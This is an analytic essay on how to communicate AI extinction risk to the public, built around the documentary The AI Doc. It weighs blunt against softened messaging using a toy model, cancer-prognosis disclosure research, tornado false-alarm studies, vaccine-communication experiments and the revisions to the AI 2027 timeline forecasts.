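The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist (2026) shows Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, going through these stages. He is about to become a father, and he asks more than 40 people about AI and whether they would have a child now.

Roher starts with people who expect disaster, including Yudkowsky and Leahy. Tallerico's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (2026) reports that Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, says he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". Roher panics, and his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, worries that he has become too depressed. Screen Daily's *The AI Doc Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) reports that her worry prompts him to look for optimists. They promise him a world without poverty or disease. He then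 turns to critics of AI's present harms, such as deepfakes and inequality, and to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Roher then offers a hopeful ending, with babies and the idea that people have adapted to earlier upheavals. Lindy "trashes his ending", as Kojder (2026) puts it in *Movie Review*, and pushes for a call to action. In the real ending, Roher and Harris urge viewers to contact politicians and press for an international treaty, and a QR code leads to a campaign website. The audience sees Roher replace a reassuring ending with a conditional one.

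The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admires the film but doesn't think it makes a case for optimism. In *Movie Review*, he describes its second part as a quest to stop freaking out, "regardless of the underlying truth". He reads the title as being about how a frightened man came to want a hopeful view, not about whether that view is correct. Roher's own words partly support this. Lindy says in the film that the world is always ending and always beginning, and Roher told Toronto Life in *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, "I choose to believe that."

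Mowshowitz also noticed that the optimists hardly argue. They point out that technology has helped people before, which doesn't answer the worry about building something smarter than people. He thinks giving them a fair hearing lets outsiders see how little they have to say. If so, an attentive viewer will realise that nobody in the film has answered the fears raised in the first half hour.

The Upworthy writer took it differently. She quoted an optimist's claim that things have historically got much better and added, "Fair point?" She decided that both sides were right and that people would "inevitably—and hopefully—figure this out, too". She also came away wanting independent oversight and public pressure on politicians, so the ending partly worked. But she accepted the call to action without the alarm that was supposed to make it urgent. She is only one viewer, though she belongs to the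 audience a softer film is meant to win over.

### What reviewers made of the hope

Reviewers disagreed about whether the ending of *The AI Doc* was comforting. Murray (2026), in the review *The AI Doc*, welcomed a "comforting conclusion" in which millions of small changes add up, but admitted not knowing what changes to make. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) found only the message that both sides have problems and everyone must do their best, and called this generic and unproductive. Reviews on Reels' *The AI Doc* (2026) also called the message generic, but suggested that holding powerful people accountable may be the most practical advice Roher could give without pretending to have answers.

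The Nonfics review of *The AI Doc* praises Roher for following the doom and the hope with a third act that other issue documentaries lack. The critic still doubts that people will do their part, and expects most to follow Dario Amodei's advice in the film to do whatever they were going to do anyway.

These reactions suggest that a conditional ending can sound reassuring when its conditions are vague. Roher's team left many of the specifics to *The AI Doc*, a Center for Humane Technology web page for people who have seen the film. It offers a discussion guide, a movement to join and a roadmap with seven principles for laws and product design. Viewers who never visit the page miss most of this. The film therefore delays both the bleakest forecasts and the details of what to do.

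Roher doesn't seem to have softened his own view. In WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026), he said that if people walk a narrow path between the good and the bad, "I think it will be OK." In October, after a series of AI-driven hacks, he said "I'm really scared" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). This may not be a change of mind, because fear was why he made the film.

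However, the ending is much softer than the views of some people he interviewed. MIRI published answers for viewers who wanted its full position, which is that AI will kill everyone if companies keep building it. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who thinks the film spreads panic, complains in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that viewers never learn that Leahy has called for a 20-year pause and doesn't expect humanity to survive the century. MIRI and Weiss-Blatt would both rather viewers heard such views now, MIRI because it hopes viewers will come to share its own, and Weiss-Blatt because she thinks Leahy's would make viewers trust him less.

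### A rough model of the cost of waiting

Whether a softer film is worth the delay depends partly on how much time is left. Suppose people have *D* years to influence what happens with AI. A blunt film informs *N* people at once, which gives *N* × *D* informed person-years. A soft film engages *M* people, who all realise the danger *d* years later, which gives *M* × (*D* − *d*). The soft film does better only if *M*/*N* is greater than *D*/(*D* − *d*). The table shows how many times as many people the soft film must engage. This model is only illustrative.

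| Years left | Six-month delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | Too late for any audience |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

Suppose the blunt film engages 100,000 people immediately and the soft one engages 140,000 a year later. If three years are left, the blunt film produces 300,000 person-years of engagement and the soft one 280,000. If ten are left, the blunt film produces 1 million and the soft one 1.26 million. Two directors who disagree only about timelines could therefore choose opposite endings. Harris told the Associated Press that the risk is a "single-digit number of years" away, a range that includes timelines favoring either film.

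A director who doesn't know how much time is left can average over the possibilities. If three years and ten years are equally likely, the blunt film gives an average of 6.5 years per person and the soft one 5.5, so the soft film needs about 1.18 times the audience to match it.

The model's most favourable assumption for the soft film is that every viewer eventually realises the truth. If only half do, every figure in the table doubles. With ten years left, a one-year delay raises the required audience by 11%, and if half the viewers never realise the truth, that larger audience doubles. Someone with long timelines should therefore worry less about viewers who realise it late than about those who may never realise it, as the Upworthy writer has not so far.

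It is also unclear whether a softer message draws a larger audience. Spartz's video took off only after he gave it a darker title. Videos about AI 2027, a story best known for its extinction ending, have also done well, and one YouTuber's did about eight times as well as her average. The AI Doc earned about $1.3 million in cinemas, or roughly 110,000 tickets at $12 each. By September it was on Netflix and available to hundreds of millions of people, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), though that figure doesn't show how many watched it. The film's balance probably helped it win supporters, since both a MIRI employee and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon praised it, but nobody released a blunt version for comparison.

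### What the model leaves out

The model treats every year as equally useful. If a parliament votes on a treaty in six months, people who realise the danger in twelve months can't help with that vote, however many there are. If the important vote is in four years, a one-year delay may do very little harm.

It also leaves out the people whom viewers go on to convince. Suppose the number of informed people grows by 50% a year as they talk to friends, and what matters is how many there are at the end. A soft film with a one-year delay then needs an initial audience 1.5 times as large, even if ten years are left, because it misses a year of growth.

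People who see the soft film can still help during the delay. In the Engagious groups, people supported safety laws whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and a viewer who wants independent oversight can campaign for it without knowing the director's estimate of the odds. This favours the soft film if the goal is rules on AI testing, but the case for it is much weaker if the goal is a pause, because Roniger found the most support for a pause among readers of her frightening article.

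Events may shorten the delay without help from filmmakers. When Roher and Tyrell began work, experts told them to expect lost jobs and political fights over surveillance and autonomous weapons within two years. In POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, Roher says these became headlines "almost like clockwork". A viewer who has partly absorbed a warning may take the next incident as confirmation. But people who need an incident to convince them learn about a risk only after something has gone wrong.

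### What happened when doctors started telling patients

Doctors once favoured delay too. In its first code of ethics, in 1847, the American Medical Association warned them against gloomy predictions and called the physician "the minister of hope and comfort to the sick". Donald Oken surveyed 219 doctors for *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961), and about 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. By 1979, in a similar survey by Dennis Novack and colleagues, 97% preferred to tell them.

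The law left an exception called therapeutic privilege, which lets a doctor withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient. An American appeals court set limits on this privilege in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), after a surgeon failed to warn a 19-year-old of a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The court accepted that disclosure makes some patients too distraught to decide rationally, but it did not allow doctors to stay silent merely because the truth might lead a patient to refuse treatment the doctor thought necessary. By the same standard, the director could leave out her odds if they would make viewers ill, but not because viewers might respond in a way she dislikes.

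Later studies suggest that honest conversations do less harm than doctors feared. *Outcomes of Prognostic Disclosure* (Enzinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) studied 590 patients with advanced cancer. Seventy-one per cent wanted to know their life expectancy, but only about 18% recalled a doctor telling them. Among patients willing to estimate how long they would live, the median estimate was 12 months for those who recalled being told and 48 months for the others. Those who recalled being told were much more accurate, and they weren't sadder, more anxious or on worse terms with their doctors.

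Knowing earlier also seems to change decisions. Wright, Zhang and colleagues (2008) followed 332 dying cancer patients. Of those who had discussed the end of life with a doctor, 4% spent time in intensive care in their last week, compared with 12% of the others. Rates of depression weren't significantly different between the two groups. People can also stay hopeful after hearing honest news. Mack, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that parents of children with cancer felt more hopeful about what doctors told them when they heard more about the prognosis.

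These studies observed conversations that doctors and patients had chosen to have, so calmer patients may have been more likely to have them. Van Vliet and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by running an experiment. They showed 104 women, about half of them breast cancer survivors, videos in which an actor playing a doctor gave bad news. Women who heard an explicit prognosis were less uncertain and no more anxious than those who heard a vague one. It also helped when the doctor promised not to abandon the patient. However, none of the women was hearing news about her own health.

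Gentle communication can also fail to get the message across. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,193 Americans receiving chemotherapy for advanced cancer. The treatment was very unlikely to cure them, but 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with bowel cancer hadn't understood this. Patients who rated their doctor's communication most highly were more likely to be mistaken. A film that leaves its audience grateful and comforted may also fail to convey its message.

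### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

A cancer doctor can base a prognosis of "about a year" on thousands of earlier patients. The director's 60% deserves much less confidence because we have no record of other civilisations building superintelligence.

A doctor can also ask how much a patient wants to know, watch his face, stop, and see him again next week. The director is talking to everyone at once and won't be there afterwards. Her title and trailer can warn people what they will hear, which gives them some choice, but she can't adjust the news for a viewer who arrives frightened. This is a reason to take more care over how she tells people, and to give them somewhere to turn afterwards.

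Delay is also worse in her case because telling voters about the danger could change what governments do about AI, while telling a dying patient the prognosis rarely changes the course of the disease. And a patient who prefers not to know bears most of the consequences himself, whereas a public that learns too late also leaves children and people in other countries exposed.

### Whether bleak messages about AI harm people

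Some people find the bleak view distressing. In The AI Doc, Roher breaks down in front of his parents at the thought of his son's future, and about six months after the film opened in cinemas he said he was still struggling to "compartmentalize" what he had learned. Readers of "Death with Dignity" described similar distress in 2022. In experiments in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi showed that even headlines about catastrophe raise fear, but they didn't measure whether that fear disrupted anyone's sleep, work or health. The evidence of lasting harm is therefore mostly anecdotal.

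A bleak forecast can also affect decisions that people can't reverse. In Roher's film, Yudkowsky says he won't have children as things stand, and many of the others who fear extinction also say no when Roher asks about having children. A viewer who follows their example may give up having children because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Mowshowitz would disagree with them even if the forecast were right, because he thinks any time a child gets is worth having. A director can report her odds without suggesting that they settle whether anyone else should have children.

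Roher worries more about resignation. In Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, he responds to people who think everyone is doomed with the example of Sora, a video generator that OpenAI shut down after heavy criticism. "Collective action matters," he says. It isn't a strong example, because OpenAI may have closed Sora for costing too much, as Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* points out. People can also do nothing without hearing a bleak message, like the viewers the Nonfics critic expects to carry on as before.

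The most serious case is an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a burning bottle at the gate and later threatened to burn down OpenAI's offices. Thubron reports in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that police found him carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and discussed "our impending extinction". He faces charges including attempted murder. Two days later, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the same house, but Thubron reports no link to fears about AI.

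The document makes it likely that belief in extinction was part of the motive, but it doesn't show that the belief was enough to cause the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that details about the man's mental health emerged at a hearing in July. Millions of people have heard the same forecasts without attacking anyone. Still, bleak messages may push a very few people towards violence, and experiments with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss an effect that rare.

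A softer film probably would not have helped. The man had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, about two years before the attack, so he already knew the bleak view. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes an essay in which he blamed "a few insecure men at the top" and asked whether people should just let it happen. His essay gives a director reason to be wary of ending on anger at AI executives. She could direct the anger at the race instead, as Harris does when he describes companies and countries that each fear losing to the others.

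PauseAI condemned the attack and said the man's only involvement in its work was 34 messages, one of which a moderator warned him about. It also argued that people with real concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to act on them. If that is right, leaving the argument unfinished is also risky, because viewers may reach the worst conclusion by themselves, when the film no longer gives them anything to do. Harris wants people to watch The AI Doc with friends, colleagues or their church group. This is good advice for a bleak film, since viewers will have company when they work out what it means.

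## How endings affect public trust over time

The director's film will still be online in 2030, when viewers will know more about AI and perhaps about her. If she ended on a 60% chance of disaster and nothing terrible has happened, they may decide that she raised a false alarm. They may decide that she was trying to manage their feelings if she ended on hope and they learn that she privately expected disaster.

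Nobody has tracked an audience's trust for years after a film about AI. The best evidence on failed warnings comes from weather forecasting, and the best on candour comes from research on vaccines.

### What false alarms do to people who rely on warnings

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed households within a month of severe storms about what they did when warned. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to protect themselves. Their odds of taking any protective action were estimated to be about 18% lower for each additional 10 percentage points in that rate.

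Yet almost 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had a false alarm rate above 50%. It would be odd for people to respond to a rate they don't notice, so some other difference between counties may explain part of the link. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution.

Other studies disagree about the effect of false alarms. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* linked frequent false alarms to more deaths and injuries. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought their warning system made errors trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a warning. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between a county's actual false alarms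 and what people did. In their four surveys of 4,162 people in the American Southeast, those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes a controlled experiment in which false alarms had a moderate effect. Participants received advice on whether to salt roads against ice. They trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less often when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were.

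False alarms therefore seem to reduce trust, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The director may still be in a weaker position than a weather forecaster, because a quarter of tornado warnings come true and most people have seen pictures of a tornado, whereas she gives one warning about something that has never happened.

The director can influence whether people think the warning was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, the largest group described forecasters who had good reason to warn but turned out to be wrong. Another 35% described a warning without just cause, and a few of them said forecasters had lied. A viewer who remembers the director's evidence is more likely to think she had good reason to warn than one who remembers only a frightening number.

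### What openness costs and what it protects

Openness can make a message less persuasive. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. People who read a plain account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

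Like the vaccine, the director's treaty is something she recommends that has drawbacks. If she admits that governments will probably not sign it and that a 15% risk would remain even if they did, some viewers may support it less, but viewers would have more reason to trust her. Her line that "some experts see cause for concern" is closer to the vague reassurance, which gained nothing.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested a balanced message about COVID vaccines against one written to persuade. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. Those readers resemble the viewers the director most needs to reach, who think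 AI takeover is science fiction.

The experiment most relevant to a failed forecast is by Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a new vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective. The other half heard that it was 50% to 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Everyone then learned that the best research put its effectiveness nearer 40%.

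Both groups trusted the official equally at first, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust. After the bad news, trust fell further among people who had heard the single figure than among those who had heard the range (*d* = 0.34), even though the range was also wrong, since 40% lies outside it. The confident official had also promised that restrictions would end, while the other had only expressed hope that they would, and this promise may explain part of the difference.

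### Officials who softened a message for the public's good

In the early 1990s, British ministers told the public that beef was safe to eat despite an epidemic of mad cow disease (BSE) in cattle. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. A public inquiry later concluded that officials had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. It found that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake, that the public felt betrayed, and that confidence in what the government said about risk also suffered (quoted in the parliamentary record, Hansard, 2000).

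The Health Foundation notes that the inquiry also found the government had not lied. Officials believed the risk to humans was remote, and The Independent quotes the finding that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". They sincerely expected a good outcome, but they lost the public's trust by sounding surer than the evidence allowed. A director who ends on reassurance while expecting disaster would be much harder to defend.

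In a more deliberate case, Anthony Fauci, then the best-known American health official, raised his public estimate of how many people needed immunity before COVID would stop spreading widely. Early in the pandemic he said 60–70%, and by December 2020 he was saying up to 85%. Marginal Revolution's *Dr. Fauci, Straussian* (2020) quotes a New York Times report that he had raised the figure slowly and deliberately, partly because of new science and partly because of a gut feeling about what the country was ready to hear. He told the newspaper that when polls showed more Americans willing to be vaccinated, he thought "I can nudge this up a bit".

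Days later, Fauci denied deliberately moving the target for herd immunity. KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%* (2020) reports that he said he had based his figures on measles, not polls. The science alone may have justified every change, but someone who had read both interviews couldn't tell how much of any later figure was Fauci's estimate and how much was his judgement of the public's mood.

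Neither case measures how much trust the softening itself destroyed. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a rough idea of the harm that poor official communication can do. It reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people who already distrust officials may blame them too readily.

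### How much a quiet year should count against a warning

To judge a warning fairly, viewers need to know how likely a period without a catastrophe was if the warning was correct. Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance of catastrophe within a year. If the risk stayed at 20% every year, the chance of three years in a row without a catastrophe would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, roughly the same as the chance of a coin landing heads.

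| Quiet years in a row | Chance if the yearly risk is 1% | If it is 20% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 80% | 5% |
| 3 | 97% | 51% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | Practically zero |

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe within a year, another gives 95%, and a viewer thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a catastrophe, the viewer should be about 94% sure that the lower figure is the better of the two, because that outcome is 16 times as likely under the first forecast (80%) as under the second (5%).

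The same method shows when to give up on the forecaster who said 20% a year and side with a sceptic who said 1%. After three quiet years, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.9. After ten, the factor is 8.4, and a viewer who started out undecided should side with the sceptic.

Christiano called the risk "high", but his September estimate of 15% left an 85% chance that nothing would happen for three years. If nothing has happened by November 2029, people will say he was wrong, because few will do this arithmetic and many will remember only the word "high".

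The director's 60% estimate has a different weakness, which is that she gave no date for it. If she meant within three years, there was a 40% chance of three quiet years. If she meant within ten years, with the same risk each year, the chance was 76%. Because she gave no date, her critics can say in 2030 that she was wrong, and she can keep saying she was right no matter how much time passes.

### Why the record of such warnings is lopsided

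A warning that people heed can look mistaken afterwards, as the arguments over the year 2000 repairs showed. If governments respond to a 20% yearly risk by cutting it to 5%, the chance of three years without a disaster rises from 51% to 86%, which makes those years even weaker evidence about whether the original warning was right. But a communicator can abuse this point by crediting the warning for every disaster that doesn't happen. She should say beforehand which actions would lower the risk, so that viewers can check whether anybody took them.

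Predictions of extinction also can't gain public trust by coming true, because nobody would be left to give the forecasters credit. If forecasters in 100 worlds correctly put the chance of extinction this year at 20%, humanity would die out in 20 of those worlds, and survivors in the other 80 would point to a failed prediction. Survivors could always truthfully say that "every prediction of human extinction has been wrong," however accurate the forecasters were.

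This doesn't excuse the forecaster who said 95%, because only five worlds in 100 would have survived if that figure was right. But it does mean that people need another way to judge forecasters, and the obvious one is to check their predictions about nearer events. Kokotajlo, for example, published a forecast in 2021 of AI's next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander considered it remarkably accurate, though he also listed its mistakes, including the prediction of a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

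### The moving dates of AI 2027

AI 2027, the scenario with the Race and Slowdown endings, has its forecast in its title. When the team began writing, Kokotajlo thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2027. By publication in April 2025, he had moved that date to 2028, and Alexander's launch post had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

In that post Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered "Sort of no". The team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that fast.

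The most likely year can easily come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028 because the total doesn't pass 50% until then.

The team disclosed the gap on the first day, but many people who see a title never read the launch post. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended the story's level of detail because a vague story is more likely to be true but gives people less to examine. That is a good reason to put dates in the story, but a weaker one for putting a date in the title, where readers can't see the uncertainty. Someone who wants to warn people about an early danger could still reply that a one-in-five chance of it justifies a prominent date.

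The forecast dates moved later over the rest of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history, and the table shows each author's median date for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
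| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The Guardian reported the change in January 2026 under a headline about an expert delaying the timeline for humanity's possible destruction. Other outlets repeated the story. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence and noted that the scientist Gary Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction.

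The team replied that journalists had compared its old most likely year with its new medians, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. Some articles had also presented the default forecast on the team's website as his, although it used Lifland's settings. The team accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. It changed the website's default and added a paragraph on uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

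In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. A critic quoted in a discussion on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centres, while AI had sped up developers' work by only 17% of what the team had predicted. Someone pointed out in reply that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projections.

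Then the forecast dates moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still.

The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive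 before 2028.

They openly acknowledged their surprise, as even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They also wrote that they had published quickly, might have made errors, and would love to be corrected. In the post's full title, however, they wrote that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". More people will probably see that title than the range in the post, as happened with AI 2027.

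The November update is another forecast, so it doesn't vindicate the scenario. If 2028 begins without AI that can do all white-collar work, the authors will have been at most mildly unlucky, since they gave that outcome a 35–65% chance too. But their dates have moved years in each direction within twenty months. A reader can reasonably trust them to report their views without putting much trust in any one date.

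### Whether doom talk is hype for AI companies

People who think a warning is advertising won't trust it, whether or not it comes true. On this view, a company that says its product could end the world is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors. Fear may also help large companies get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The charge is common enough that Alexander titled a 2026 essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

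This argument has some force against executives who warn of catastrophe while asking for money to build faster. They give up little by issuing these warnings, and quotations from them didn't persuade the conservatives in Engagious's first round of groups.

The charge of hype fits people who want to stop the companies much less well. Soares and Yudkowsky want an international ban on the product. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he expected to lose his shares as a result. Huang, whose company sells the chips and would profit from hype as much as anyone, calls the predictions harmful. A warning can also be true even when it is convenient for a company.

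Alexander's launch post introduced one member of the AI 2027 team, Jonas Vollmer, as a venture capitalist whose firm had invested early in Anthropic. Alexander offered this as evidence of good forecasting, but a sceptic could see it as a motive for exciting people about AI. The team's call in November for an industry-wide pause suggests otherwise, since a pause would presumably hurt such an investment. The director can help viewers weigh motives by saying who paid for her film and asking for something her funders wouldn't profit from.

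### Why matching public and private views makes people easier to believe

If communicators say the same thing in public and in private, a leaked message won't reveal a contradiction. Coxon complained that AI executives didn't do this. Consistency lets listeners trust that communicators mean what they say, though it isn't evidence that their forecasts are right.

People who soften their views also make others harder to believe. Suppose 50 communicators think the risk is 10% and another 50 think it is 60%, but half of the second group say 10% in public to seem reasonable. The audience then hears 75 people say 10%, although their average private estimate is about 27%. A listener who knows about the softening will therefore adjust all 75 figures upward, including the 50 that were honest.

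Candour may make a film less believable at first. Roniger's readers found her frightening article less credible than her hopeful one. Nobody knows whether they would have trusted the frightening article's writer more a year later. The vaccine experiments make that plausible, but they don't show that trust lasts for years.

### How to word a forecast that might fail

A few seconds of narration can protect the director against both kinds of lost trust, whether the pictures show a working treaty or a failed one. For example, she could say, "Without a deal, I think there's about a 60% chance that we lose control of AI by 2036. Even if I'm right, we'll probably get through the next three years."

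Stating a probability prevents the kind of confusion that followed Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability the company gave its forecast, because "we expect" suggested more than 50% and other statements didn't. In the road-salting experiment, warnings were also more effective when they included the probability.

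A predicted date needs a range, for the reason Batteux and colleagues found, but the range has to be narrow enough that it could turn out to be wrong. If the director said "between 2027 and 2100", she could never be wrong and viewers would have no way to check her prediction. She could instead give a range that she thinks has an 80% chance of containing the date, and accept that one in five such ranges should miss.

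Corrections need to be as easy to find as the forecast. The American weather service has no system for telling people that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism. The director can't easily re-edit a film after its release, but she can put the date of her estimate on screen and list her current and all past figures on a web page. She should report the same statistic each time, because the AI 2027 team's experience shows how easily journalists report a correction as a retreat.
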